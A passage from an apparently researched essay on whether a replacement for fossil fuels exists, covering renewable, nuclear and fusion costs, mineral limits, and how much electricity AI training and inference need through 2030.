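| Plateau | Technology levels off near or somewhat above today's level | Stagnation |
| Posthuman condition | Lifespans, minds or bodies change almost beyond recognition | Only if society overcame the shortage |

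Permanent regression does not fit neatly into any of these. Bostrom would call it an *existential disaster*, his term for an event that destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential.

He thinks endless cycles of collapse are unlikely, because their cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone, and no civilisation could ever learn to prevent it. Fuel depletion is an especially unlikely cause, because each civilisation would leave less fuel for the next, so the cycle would eventually end.

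The number of attempts matters even if the cycle cannot go on forever. Suppose that each industrial civilisation has a 50% chance of reaching lasting safety and otherwise falls, and that survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding. With unlimited attempts, the overall chance of success is

0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 91%.

If there is only enough coal for one more attempt, the chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 72.5%. If Hoyle is right and there is no second attempt, it is 50%. On these invented numbers, most of the benefit comes from the first recovery, which supports MacAskill's case for saving some coal even if it would not last through several collapses.

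Bostrom also considers a plateau at today's level implausible, since progress would have had to stop just after the fastest change in human history. He calculates that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half-century, it would be almost 50 times larger by 2100. This is a weak reply to premise 4, which denies that such growth can continue. His stronger argument is that if a technology is difficult only because it takes many feasible steps, the difficulty delays it but does not rule it out. Even so, society would need enough energy to keep working on it.

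### Whether a plateau would be safe

MacAskill thinks a long plateau would itself be dangerous. He compares civilisation to someone climbing a cliff without ropes, who will eventually tire and fall if they stop. He argues that if technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, people would have kept burning fossil fuels until the fuel ran out, with no good way to limit climate change.

He also worries that the risk of war or an engineered pandemic adds up over time. If the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe is 0.1% a year, society has a 90% chance of surviving a century but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

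The fuel problem is less serious for a society that plateaus at today's level, because people now know how to make solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear reactors. A stable society running on flows of energy such as sunlight and wind would mostly have to replace equipment as it wears out. If solar panels last 30 years and take one year to generate the energy used to make them, replacing them takes about 3% of their output. Metal would need more care. If recycling lost 5% of it every 30 years, 60% of the original stock would remain after 300 years and 18% after a thousand.

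Population growth could also upset the balance. Bostrom remarks that if present conditions somehow froze, Malthus would eventually be proved right. Families who had more children than average would make up a growing share of each generation, until the population reached the limit of its food or energy supply. Birth rates are now falling in most of the world, so this would take many generations, but a society that stayed in a steady state for thousands of years would have to deal with it.

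Renewable energy does not reduce the 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe. MacAskill's argument for continued technological progress therefore still applies to a society with all the energy it needs, provided that new inventions reduce the risk more than they add to it. The record is mixed, since the twentieth century produced both antibiotics and nuclear weapons.

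## Whether a replacement for fossil fuels already exists

Premise 4 applies only if nothing already on sale can do the work of coal, oil and gas at a bearable price.

### How much energy there is

Of the 170,000 terawatts (TW) of sunlight that reach the Earth, only around 25,000 arrive at ground level on land, and solar panels can cover only a small part of that land. People use nearly 20 TW, but much of that escapes as waste heat and doesn't need to be replaced. A world that ran almost entirely on electricity might do today's work with about 10 TW. The world now generates an average of 3.7 TW of electricity.

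In *Observation-based solar and wind power capacity factors and power densities* (2018), Lee Miller and David Keith calculated how much power American solar and wind farms produce per square metre of land. Solar farms averaged 5.4 watts and wind farms 0.5. At those rates, generating 10 TW would take 1.9 million square kilometres of solar farms, about the area of Sudan or 1.2% of the world's land. Wind farms would take an area larger than Russia, though farmers can use the ground between turbines.

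The Earth gives off 47 TW of heat, but at under 0.1 watts per square metre, this flow is too spread out to run a power station. Geothermal plants use heat that has built up in the rock over a very long time, so they draw down a stock, although an enormous one.

The uranium supply would last over a century at the present rate of use, but only twelve years if it had to generate all the world's electricity, because nuclear plants now supply about 9% of that electricity. Breeder reactors would make the uranium last roughly sixty times as long. The main replier in *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed* says that thorium, another nuclear fuel, might supply a hundred times as much energy as uranium. Deuterium, the heavy hydrogen in seawater, could in principle supply 20 TW for more than 20 billion years, far longer than the Sun will last, but nobody can yet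 generate commercial electricity from it.

### Solar power with batteries

Analysts compare power plants by *levelised cost*, which is the lifetime cost of a plant divided by the electricity it generates. The average for new plants was $44 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for solar and $33 for onshore wind, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a study for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 were cheaper than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant. Grid batteries cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage, nearly 30% less than a year earlier and 95% less than in 2010.

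Cheap batteries matter because solar plants need storage to replace coal at night. According to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026), a solar plant with enough storage to run around the clock costs $54 to $82 per MWh in very sunny regions. New coal power in China costs $70 to $85, and new gas power more than $100. But the cost of gas power depends heavily on location. Dardour and colleagues report costs near $100 in Italy, Germany and Japan but only $50 to $60 where gas is cheap, which round-the-clock solar does not yet beat.

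"Around the clock" also means something looser here than it does for a coal plant. IRENA's standard is 95% reliability, so the shortfall could total 18 days a year. Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025) finds that the sunniest places can get 97% of the way to constant supply for $104 per MWh at the prices of the time. Balkan Green Energy News' *Solar has become dispatchable anytime at low cost* covers another Ember study with a more modest goal, storing half of a solar plant's daytime output for the evening. That raises the cost from $43 to $76 per MWh but does not cover cloudy weeks or the darker season.

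Nearly all the cost comes at the start. Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run close to 24/365* describes a system with 6 GW of panels and 17 gigawatt-hours of batteries for each gigawatt of steady output. At IRENA's 2025 prices, each steady kilowatt would take

6 × $667 + 17 × $140 ≈ $6,400

to build. A new American gas plant takes about $2,400 per kilowatt, then has to buy fuel for decades. If the owner of the solar system borrows at 5% and repays over 25 years, the loan adds about $55 to the cost of each MWh. At 10% it adds about $85. Poor countries with plenty of sun often pay the higher rate, and Dardour and colleagues consider the cost of capital, not technology, to be the main obstacle there.

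### The pace of building

The world installed 605 GW of solar panels in 2025, according to an IEA figure cited in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), though IRENA counts just over 500 GW. Solar output rose by 600 TWh that year, which averages only about 70 GW because the sun is often low or absent. IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that this was the largest one-year rise from any source, outside recoveries from economic crises, and that it covered around 70% of the growth in electricity generation. Solar panels now generate over 8% of the world's electricity.

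If the world kept adding 0.07 TW of solar power a year, it would never reach 10 TW. Panels last about 30 years, so the total would level off at around 2 TW, when each year's new panels only replaced old ones. If installations instead kept growing by 12% a year, as the IEA says they did in 2025, solar could reach 10 TW in about 25 years, but by then factories would have to make about 17 times as many panels a year as they do now.

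WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026) reports that the IEA expects the world to add almost 4,800 GW of renewable capacity from 2026 to 2031, an average of about 800 GW a year and no faster than in 2025. The IEA has underestimated solar many times, and factories are not limiting its growth, since the LessWrong replier estimates that China can make about a terawatt of panels a year. But the replier blames connection queues for most delays, and these could make the forecast right this time.

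Clean energy has so far slowed the growth of fossil-fuel use without reversing it. The IEA estimates that clean technologies added since 2019, from solar panels to electric cars, save about 7% of the world's annual fossil-fuel use. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) reports that renewables would generate half of all electricity by 2035 if governments carry out their announced policies. Renewables would still not supply the other half, or most of the energy that people use in forms other than electricity.

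### Winter, steel and aeroplanes

A battery that charges and discharges daily for 20 years delivers about 7,300 times its capacity. At $140 per kilowatt-hour, and ignoring interest, storage adds about $19 per MWh. A battery that stores solar power from summer for use in winter discharges only 20 times over the same period, which raises the cost to $7,000 per MWh, and no plausible fall in battery prices would bring that down to the cost of daily storage.

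Other methods of seasonal storage exist, though few companies have used them at scale. *Large-scale electricity storage* (2023), a Royal Society study that used 37 years of British weather data, found that a grid powered by wind and sun might need up to 100 TWh of storage. It proposed using spare electricity to make hydrogen and storing it in salt caverns. Converting electricity to hydrogen and back loses more than half the energy, but a cavern is far cheaper than a battery. Countries near the equator need much less seasonal storage, and those with large dams or strong winter winds also need less.

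Some industries would still have reasons to burn fuel even with a better grid. The table gives rough estimates of how much electricity known substitutes would need at current production levels.

| Use | Substitute | Electricity needed | Share of 2025 world generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel from iron ore | Hydrogen in place of coal | 4,600 TWh | 14% |
| Cement | Electric kilns | 2,800 TWh | 9% |
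| Nitrogen fertiliser | Hydrogen from water in place of natural gas | 1,800 TWh | 6% |
| Aviation | Kerosene made from hydrogen and carbon dioxide | 8,000 TWh | 25% |

None of these needs a scientific breakthrough. Norsk Hydro was making fertiliser with hydrogen from water by the end of the 1920s, and Germany made liquid fuel without oil during the Second World War. The Swedish project HYBRIT delivered its first hydrogen-made steel in 2021. Electric cement kilns are the least developed of the four. Limestone itself releases carbon dioxide, which makes cement hard to clean up but doesn't affect whether fuel runs out. Aviation needs the most electricity because long flights would have to use synthetic kerosene. Batteries are too heavy, storing about a fortieth as much energy per kilogram as kerosene. Synthetic kerosene works in existing engines but costs several times as much as the ordinary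 kind. Someone who could no longer afford to fly would be poorer, but that would hardly be a return to pre-industrial life.

### Fission and deep heat

France has already replaced fossil fuels with nuclear fission across most of its grid. It built more than fifty reactors in about two decades from the 1970s, and they came to supply around three-quarters of its electricity. Western countries have since become much worse at building reactors. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, finished in 2024, were seven years late and cost about $35 billion instead of $14 billion. At about $16,000 per kilowatt, they cost two and a half times as much as the solar and battery system above. China and South Korea build reactors for a fraction of the Vogtle price, which suggests that the difficulty lies more in management, regulation and practice than in reactor physics.

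Builders started work on just over 12 GW of reactors in 2025. Once finished, they will generate about a sixth as much electricity as the solar panels added that year. Newsday reports that the IEA expects nuclear capacity to grow by at least a third by 2035, after years of stagnation. Nuclear power supplies 9% of the world's electricity, so a third more would not replace coal, but reactors run through the winter, when solar power is weakest.

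Conventional geothermal plants need hot, wet, porous rock, which few places have. In *enhanced geothermal* systems, engineers drill into hot dry rock, fracture it and pump water through the cracks. They use horizontal drilling borrowed from the shale industry, where it helped postpone peak oil. Fervo Energy, an American company, ran a small test plant in Nevada in 2023 and then began a much larger one in Utah, with plans for 100 megawatts in 2026 and 500 by 2028. The IEA's *The Future of Geothermal Energy* (2024) estimated that costs could fall by 80% by 2035, to around $50 per MWh. Geothermal power overall averaged $89 per MWh in IRENA's figures for 2025. The cost of enhanced geothermal power over decades is still unknown, since the rock around a well cools with use.

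### Fusion

Fusion is the only candidate on the list that still has to be invented. It joins the nuclei of light atoms, usually deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen), in a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their nuclei. Announcements of "net energy" usually refer to the *plasma gain*, the fusion energy released divided by the energy that heats the fuel. The relevant measure for a power station is the *plant gain*, the electricity it generates divided by the electricity it uses.

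Plant gain can be much lower than plasma gain. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, is designed for a plasma gain of 10, or 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. ITER will have no turbines, but if a power station captured all 550 megawatts and turned 40% of it into electricity, it would generate 220 megawatts. Heaters with an efficiency of 40% would use 125 megawatts of that electricity, and magnets, pumps and refrigerators perhaps another 75. The plant gain would be 1.1, with 20 megawatts left to sell.

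The best plasma gain so far comes from the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a pellet of fuel. In December 2022 it became the first experiment to release more fusion energy than the lasers delivered to the target, and in April 2025 it produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of just over 4. But the lasers draw around 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and the output, converted into electricity, would have supplied about 1% of that. More efficient lasers would help a great deal, but a power station would also have to fire several times a second, and the facility manages about one shot a day. No reactor that holds the plasma with magnets has beaten the gain of 0.67 that the European reactor JET reached in 1997.

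| Project | Earlier plan | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| ITER | First plasma in 2016 | Research from 2034, deuterium–tritium fuel from 2039 (plan of 2024) |
| SPARC, a test reactor by Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Running in 2025 | Start in 2027 (plan of January 2026) |
| Polaris, a prototype by Helion | Net electricity in 2024 | Fusion with deuterium and tritium announced in February 2026, without net electricity |
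| Helion's first power station | Electricity for Microsoft in 2028 | Construction began in 2025 |

Forecasts of fusion power were already too optimistic in 1955, when the physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy by predicting controlled fusion power within two decades. The delay since then is partly due to a lack of money. A 1980 American law aimed for a demonstration plant around 2000, but Congress never provided the funds. Private companies now have billions of dollars and much stronger magnets, so the old record is not a fair measure of their chances. But even if a first plant opened in the early 2030s, thousands more would have to follow to matter to civilisation's energy supply. These plants would also have to make their own tritium from lithium, because a gigawatt of fusion power uses about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, more than the world's entire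 civilian stock.

### The mineral objection

Simon Michaux, a geologist who worked at the Geological Survey of Finland, argues that there isn't enough metal for the solar panels, cars and batteries that would replace fossil fuels. He estimated that one generation of all the equipment needed would take about 4.5 billion tonnes of copper and more than 900 million tonnes of lithium. *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2025*, by the United States Geological Survey, puts world copper reserves at 980 million tonnes and resources, which also include poorer and undiscovered deposits, at about 5.6 billion tonnes.

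A rough calculation shows where Michaux's result comes from. It is based on the 10 TW solar world, with 1.5 billion electric cars and 12 hours of grid battery storage.

| Metal | Needed with 12 hours of grid batteries | Needed with four weeks | Mined in 2024 | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, without new power lines | 550 million tonnes | 4.5 billion tonnes | 23 million tonnes | 980 million tonnes |
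| Lithium | 21 million tonnes | 680 million tonnes | 0.24 million tonnes | 30 million tonnes |
| Silver, at present use per panel | 0.9 million tonnes | 0.9 million tonnes | 0.025 million tonnes | 0.64 million tonnes |

Michaux assumed four weeks of storage in batteries, and that assumption accounts for almost all of the shortage. Critics such as Auke Hoekstra, an energy researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, consider it absurd. Four weeks is a defensible length of time, since the Royal Society's hydrogen caverns would hold about a month of British demand after losses. The mistake is to put it all in batteries, which would become prohibitively expensive long before the lithium ran out.

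Reserves can also grow. Known lithium reserves rose from about 4 million tonnes in 2008 to 30 million in 2024, even as mining expanded many times over. In *Future demand for electricity generation materials under different climate mitigation scenarios* (2023), Seaver Wang and colleagues compared 75 scenarios and found enough of every material they studied to build the power plants. They did not include batteries, cars or transmission lines.

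Silver is the only metal in the table whose demand exceeds reserves even with modest storage. But copper can easily replace it as the conductor in solar cells, and several Chinese manufacturers have been switching to copper. The switch adds little to copper demand because each panel contains so little silver.

Copper is a more serious worry because mines may not produce it fast enough. Meeting even the smaller estimate in the table would take 24 years of mining at the current rate, with no copper left for other uses. Lawrence Cathles and Adam Simon calculated in a 2024 study for the International Energy Forum that, even without a move to electric cars, the world would have to mine more copper in the next 30 years than in all of history. New mines commonly take over 15 years to go from discovery to production. Aluminium can replace copper in most power lines, and old equipment can supply some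 of the metal for new, but neither would prevent a shortage if demand rose faster than mines could open. The copper figures suggest that supply could constrain the replacement of fossil fuels for decades, although Michaux's figures do not show an absolute limit.

### Whether AI will pay for the replacement

AI companies want a lot of electricity and can pay for it, so some people expect their demand to speed up the construction of clean power. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models when this would happen. In its model, a policymaker first decides how much renewable capacity to make available to AI. A single developer then chooses how capable an AI model to build, on a scale *x* from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best that current methods allow. Renewable electricity is cheaper than fossil power but limited, so the developer uses it first and fills any gap with fossil power, which is always available.

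Energy use grows in proportion to *x*^(1 + *α*), and the amount customers will pay grows in proportion to *x*^*λ*. (Here *λ* is not the chance of an invention, as it was in the earlier models.) The outcome depends on which grows faster.

- Scaling is *market-led* if *λ* is at least 1 + *α*, so that value keeps up with energy use.
- It is *resource-led* if *λ* is smaller, so that each further improvement takes more energy for the money it brings in.

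In a made-up example, the best possible model needs 100 units of energy and is worth $180. Energy use rises with the square of *x*, and each unit costs $1 from renewables or $2 from fossil fuels. In the market-led version, value rises with the cube of *x*. Without renewables, the best model would lose $20 and smaller ones would also lose money, so the developer builds nothing. With 20 units of renewable power, the developer saves $20, breaks even on the best model and goes straight to building it. The other 80 units come from fossil fuels, so the renewable power has raised fossil-fuel use from zero to 80 units.

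In the resource-led version, value rises in proportion to *x*. Without renewables, the developer uses about 20 units of fossil energy to build a model at 0.45 on the scale. The first 20 units of renewable power replace that fossil energy, and further renewables allow a better model without adding fossil energy.

Gui and Dai also assume that better AI reduces the damage from climate change, for example through better forecasts, so AI becomes more valuable to the policymaker as the climate worsens. When scaling is market-led, the policymaker may build just enough renewable capacity to bring about the best AI model, then stop because the last units are expensive. Gui and Dai call this the *adaptation trap*. When scaling is resource-led, the only way to get better AI is to make its energy cheaper, so the policymaker keeps building clean capacity. They call this the *adaptation pathway*.

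They fitted the model to three regions. Energy use rises with *x* to the power 2.47 in all of them.

| Case | *λ* | Share of AI's electricity from dedicated renewables | Capability *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.46 | 0.6% | 1 |
| China | 3.19 | 71.7% | 1 |
| European Union | 1.98 | 100% | 0.585 |
| European Union with American market size | 1.98 | 12.5% | 1 |

No case combines the best possible AI with fully renewable power. In the American case, the cost of building renewable capacity would have to fall by at least 77% to bring the clean share up to half. The Chinese result is sensitive to market size, and a 5% larger market cuts the clean share to 45%. Even the European result holds only if renewable power is available about 98% of the time, more than the 95% in IRENA's round-the-clock figures. Competition between developers can help by cutting their profits and making them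 more careful about energy costs, but not when the market is as rich as America's could become.

Gui and Dai describe these cases as illustrations, not measurements. They estimate each *λ* from three yearly observations, and other methods can move China or the European Union into the opposite regime, though the American result is more robust. The model also counts only renewable capacity set aside for AI, so it excludes the wind and solar power that data centres buy from the ordinary grid. It leaves out nuclear power as well.

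In the model, fossil power never runs short or becomes more expensive as people use it, so the adaptation trap could not last through real depletion. In the American case, the price of fossil power would have to rise by about 284% before the supply of renewables began to determine how far the developer scaled. Depletion could eventually raise the price that much, but only once fuel was already scarce.

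## How AI turns electricity into capability, and how far efficiency can go

Gui and Dai's model ties each level of AI capability to a fixed amount of energy. In practice that amount falls every year because engineers build better chips and researchers find better training methods. AI's energy use grows only if developers add calculations faster than efficiency improves, and so far they have added them much faster.

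### From watts to calculations

Training an AI model means adjusting its *parameters*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. The work consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions. The power it takes is

average power = total operations ÷ (training time × operations per joule).

The last term has to count all the electricity the site uses, including cooling, but only the operations the chips actually perform, so it is much lower than the figure on a chip's specification sheet. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule.

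*Scaling Intelligence* (2025) shows how much of a chip's theoretical efficiency is lost in practice. The research institute Epoch AI prepared the report for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit. Other processors, fans and networking raise the power to 1,275 watts per chip, and the rest of the site brings it to about 1,500. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so large training runs reach only 30–40% of the theoretical speed, while their servers draw perhaps 70% of full power. Each chip therefore performs about 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second on 1,050 watts, or roughly 3 × 10^11 per joule.

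Suppose that a training run takes 5 × 10^26 operations and lasts 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Its average power is

5 × 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 × 3 × 10^11) ≈ 1.9 × 10^8 watts,

or a little under 200 megawatts. This is close to a real case. Elon Musk's company xAI used roughly 4 × 10^26 operations to train its model Grok 3, released in early 2025, on 100,000 H100s at a site with a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts.

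The 100-day run uses 0.46 TWh, less than 0.002% of the electricity the world uses in a year. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, this would cost about $32 million. EPRI puts the cost of xAI's cluster at $7 billion, so if the equipment lasts five years, 100 days of use accounts for about $380 million of that. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost of equipment and electricity by only 8%. Developers can therefore afford very expensive power, and lacking a grid connection would hold them back more than a high price would.

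### From calculations to performance

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per *token* (a word or piece of a word). The run above could train a model with two trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens of text.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and measured how well each predicted text. Some error will always remain, because nobody can predict every next word. The rest shrinks as compute increases, following a smooth curve called a *scaling law*. Their fitted curve implies that ten times as much compute removes about 30% of this avoidable error, and that halving it takes about 90 times as much. A later reanalysis by researchers at Epoch AI implies that halving it takes about 50 times as much.

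On either estimate, each equal improvement requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so it takes far more energy than the one before. Developers have kept paying for these improvements because modest reductions in error have brought large gains in what models can do. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that once performance on a task starts to improve with scale, it usually keeps improving predictably. It also acknowledges that scaling trends cannot predict when AI will match people at every kind of mental work.

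Developers can also use more compute after training. *Reasoning models* write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more electricity per question but often gives better answers. They need their own training, which also works better with more compute, so EPRI does not expect them to stop training runs from growing.

### Why power doubles when compute quadruples

Compute for the largest training runs has grown by about 4.2 times a year since 2018. Their power has grown more slowly because chips have become more efficient and the runs have become longer. EPRI illustrates this with compute growing fourfold, training time by 26% and operations per joule by 40%:

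4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.27.

Power therefore more than doubles each year. The historical record shows about the same growth, a factor of 2.1 or 2.2 a year depending on which models are included. Grok 3 took about 20 times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4, trained two years earlier, but only about seven times as much power.

Longer runs use less power because they spread the same energy over more days. But research by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues suggests that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor who started later, with better chips and methods, could finish at the same time with a better model. If run length grew by 26% a year, a 100-day run would reach 400 days in six years, close to that limit.

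### The forecast for 2030

EPRI's forecast for the largest training runs of 2030 is 4 to 16 gigawatts. It assumes that

- compute grows by 3.6 to 4.9 times a year,
- operations per joule improve by 33% to 52% a year, and
- training time increases by 10% to 20% a year.

A computer program repeatedly drew a value for each of these and calculated the resulting growth in power. The middle result was 2.6 times a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. Starting from 80 megawatts, the trend value for the beginning of 2025, five years of growth at these rates give

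80 MW × 2.2^5 ≈ 4 GW and 80 MW × 2.9^5 ≈ 16 GW.

The low end continues the historical trend. The high end depends on developers buying more chips to make up for slower growth in training time, but they might accept slower growth in compute instead. Epoch AI notes that the forecast does not model whether anyone could supply this much power by 2030, and that the upper end may not be feasible.

The world's stock of chips also limits how fast single training runs can grow. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, and that this capacity grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. If the compute used in the largest run grows by a factor of 4.2 a year and its duration by 15%, the capacity it needs grows by a factor of 3.65 a year. Its share of the total would then rise tenfold in five years, to about a quarter. Even with unlimited electricity,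 single runs could not keep growing faster than total capacity for much longer after that.

Even the largest run in the forecast would use only a small share of the world's energy. At 16 gigawatts for 200 days, it would use 77 TWh, or about 0.3% of world electricity consumption in 2025. At 4 gigawatts over the same period, it would use 19 TWh.

### All data centres together

Training runs account for only some of AI's electricity use, and many data centres do no AI work. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that the world's data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of all electricity. The IEA estimates that their use grew by 17% in 2025, and that use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. It expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030.

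*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, combines shipments of servers and chips with estimates of how much power each one draws. Its 2030 figure for the United States is much higher than the IEA's.

| Area | Estimate by | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | IEA | 415 TWh | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
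| United States | IEA | about 187 TWh | not given | about 430 TWh |
| United States | Smith and colleagues | 192 TWh | about 234 TWh | 649 TWh (range 521 to 843) |

The 649 TWh would be 11.8% of American electricity, up from 4.7% in 2024. If Smith and colleagues are right about the United States and the IEA about everywhere else, the world total in 2030 will be nearly 1,170 TWh. The IEA's American figure dates from 2025, and forecasts have been rising. The 2030 range in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) is 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios.

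Smith and colleagues may overestimate the number of chips. In their main case, they assume that every custom AI chip goes to an American data centre, although Google runs some of its custom chips in Europe and Asia. Reducing shipments of all AI chips by 15% lowers the 2030 figure to 578 TWh.

Uncertainty about how companies run the chips matters more. Companies need enough servers for the busiest hours, so the main case assumes that servers answering users' requests work at only 20% of their capacity on average. An idle server still draws 20% of its rated power. If a busy one draws all of it, average power is

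0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20% = 36%

of the rating, and nearly half of that electricity goes to waiting. Some industry experts think that idle servers draw much more, because companies keep them ready to respond quickly. Raising both the idle power and the utilisation to 30% increases the national total to 782 TWh.

### Training and use

Running a trained model is called *inference*. Each query takes very little compute compared with training, but a popular model answers billions of them. Epoch AI estimates that training, inference and research experiments each account for roughly a third of AI's power demand. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for 2024 was $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research.

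Smith and colleagues assume that training's share of AI servers' power will fall from about 35% in 2024 to about 20% in 2030, as more people use AI. EPRI gives a reason to doubt that the share will fall so far. A developer with many users gains more from a better or more efficient model, so heavy use also justifies more spending on training. In a simple model of this trade-off, the best plan divides compute about equally between training and serving users.

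The lower share is hard to reconcile with the top of EPRI's forecast. In Smith and colleagues' main case, American AI servers use about 357 TWh in 2030, an average of 41 gigawatts. One-fifth of that is about 8 gigawatts for all training in the country. That could cover 4-gigawatt runs by two or three companies, but not a 16-gigawatt run. Either the largest runs will be well below 16 gigawatts, or training will keep a larger share than Smith and colleagues expect.

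The split between training and inference also affects where power is needed. Training uses huge numbers of chips that constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to put them in one place, although Google has trained models across several metropolitan areas. Inference can be fitted around a local power shortage more easily because separate queries can go to whichever data centre has spare power.

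### Better chips

Estimates of the yearly gain in operations per joule range from about 26% to 40%. The lower figure comes from 47 processors released between 2010 and 2023, and the higher one from nine of the most widely used AI chips. Nvidia's B200 is 62% more efficient than the H100, which came out two years earlier, a gain of 27% a year. Nvidia has advertised a 25-fold gain for the B200, but only for particular kinds of inference.

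The energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.6 years between 1950 and 2000, but has doubled only every 2.6 years since then. Calculating with shorter, less precise numbers can add to this gain. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could at best double the operations per joule, and EPRI assumes that this happens over five years in its upper figure of 52% a year. Developers can halve the length only a few times before the numbers become too imprecise to train with.

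If chip efficiency improves by 33% a year, it rises about fourfold in five years, or about eightfold at 52% a year. Compute that grows 4.2-fold a year increases about 1,300-fold over the same period.

Data centres waste less energy on cooling than they used to. Their *power usage effectiveness* (total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment) averages 1.1 at Google and is usually below 1.3 at other large AI sites. It cannot fall below 1, so Google could save at most another 9%. Removing all the extra power in servers would save at most half, and running chips at 100% of their theoretical speed instead of 40% would multiply output by 2.5. Achieving all three is impossible in practice, and even then the combined gain of about 5.5 times would offset little more than two years of growth in training power.

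### Better methods

Algorithmic progress also saves energy. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that matching a 2012 image-recognition model took 44 times less compute by 2019, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. The uncertainty range is five to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the yearly gain was about four times.

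If methods become three times as efficient each year and chips a third more efficient, the energy needed to train a model of a given standard falls by a factor of four each year. After five years, matching the 0.46 TWh run above would take about a thousandth as much electricity. Premise 6 therefore applies to *advances* in AI. A society short of energy could keep training models as good as today's with less and less electricity, if it could still get chips.

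Whether methods could keep improving without more compute is less clear. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small language models and measured how much worse the models became. Together with gains reported elsewhere, these innovations accounted for less than a 100-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold implied by Ho's estimate. Most of the difference came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over older designs grows with compute, so progress at small scale had been much slower than people assumed.

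Researchers also need compute to test new ideas. *AI in 2030* cites some evidence that algorithmic advances depend on growing compute, but calls this a key uncertainty, since AI could improve faster than it forecasts if compute is not the bottleneck. The published rates of algorithmic progress all come from a period of rapid compute growth, so they may be too high for a period of slower growth.

### Rebound

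Greater efficiency can increase total energy use if it makes a service cheap enough that people use much more of it. Economists call this a *rebound*. In *The Coal Question*, Jevons described how Scottish ironworks cut the coal used per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, but their total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863.

If the energy and price per task both halve and people run 50% more tasks, total energy use falls by a quarter. If they run three times as many tasks as before, it rises by half. In general, if the number of tasks is proportional to price^(−*ε*), halving the energy and price per task multiplies total energy use by 2^(*ε* − 1), so energy use rises when *ε* is above 1.

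Electricity is a small part of AI's cost, so saving it does little by itself to lower the price. The rebound in AI use comes mainly from chips that also perform more operations per dollar. EPRI estimates that operations per dollar improve by about 30% a year and operations per watt by about 40%. These gains nearly cancel out, so each dollar spent on AI chips adds a similar amount of power demand from one year to the next. AI's electricity use therefore depends mostly on how much companies spend.

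Each query uses little energy. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study on Microsoft's research site, puts the median at 0.31 watt-hours for a well-run service and finds that prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. If a billion people each made 20 such queries a day, they would use about 2.3 TWh a year, or 0.5% of what data centres use now.

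The Microsoft study estimates that long reasoning queries and *agentic* ones, in which a model carries out a series of actions, take more than ten times as much energy as ordinary queries. The IEA says that some tasks, including video generation, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much as simple text. If one in a hundred of those 20 billion daily queries took a thousand times as much energy, the annual total would rise from 2.3 to 25 TWh.

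The IEA estimates that energy per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. Some of this growth comes from training and from new abilities that people would have paid for anyway, rather than from rebound. The reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests rebound more strongly. Its V3 model matched a leading American model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, with about a tenth of the training compute and around 3 megawatts of power. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, all the largest American cloud companies announced big increases in AI investment. They had other reasons to invest, but the news of cheaper training clearly did not lead them to build less.

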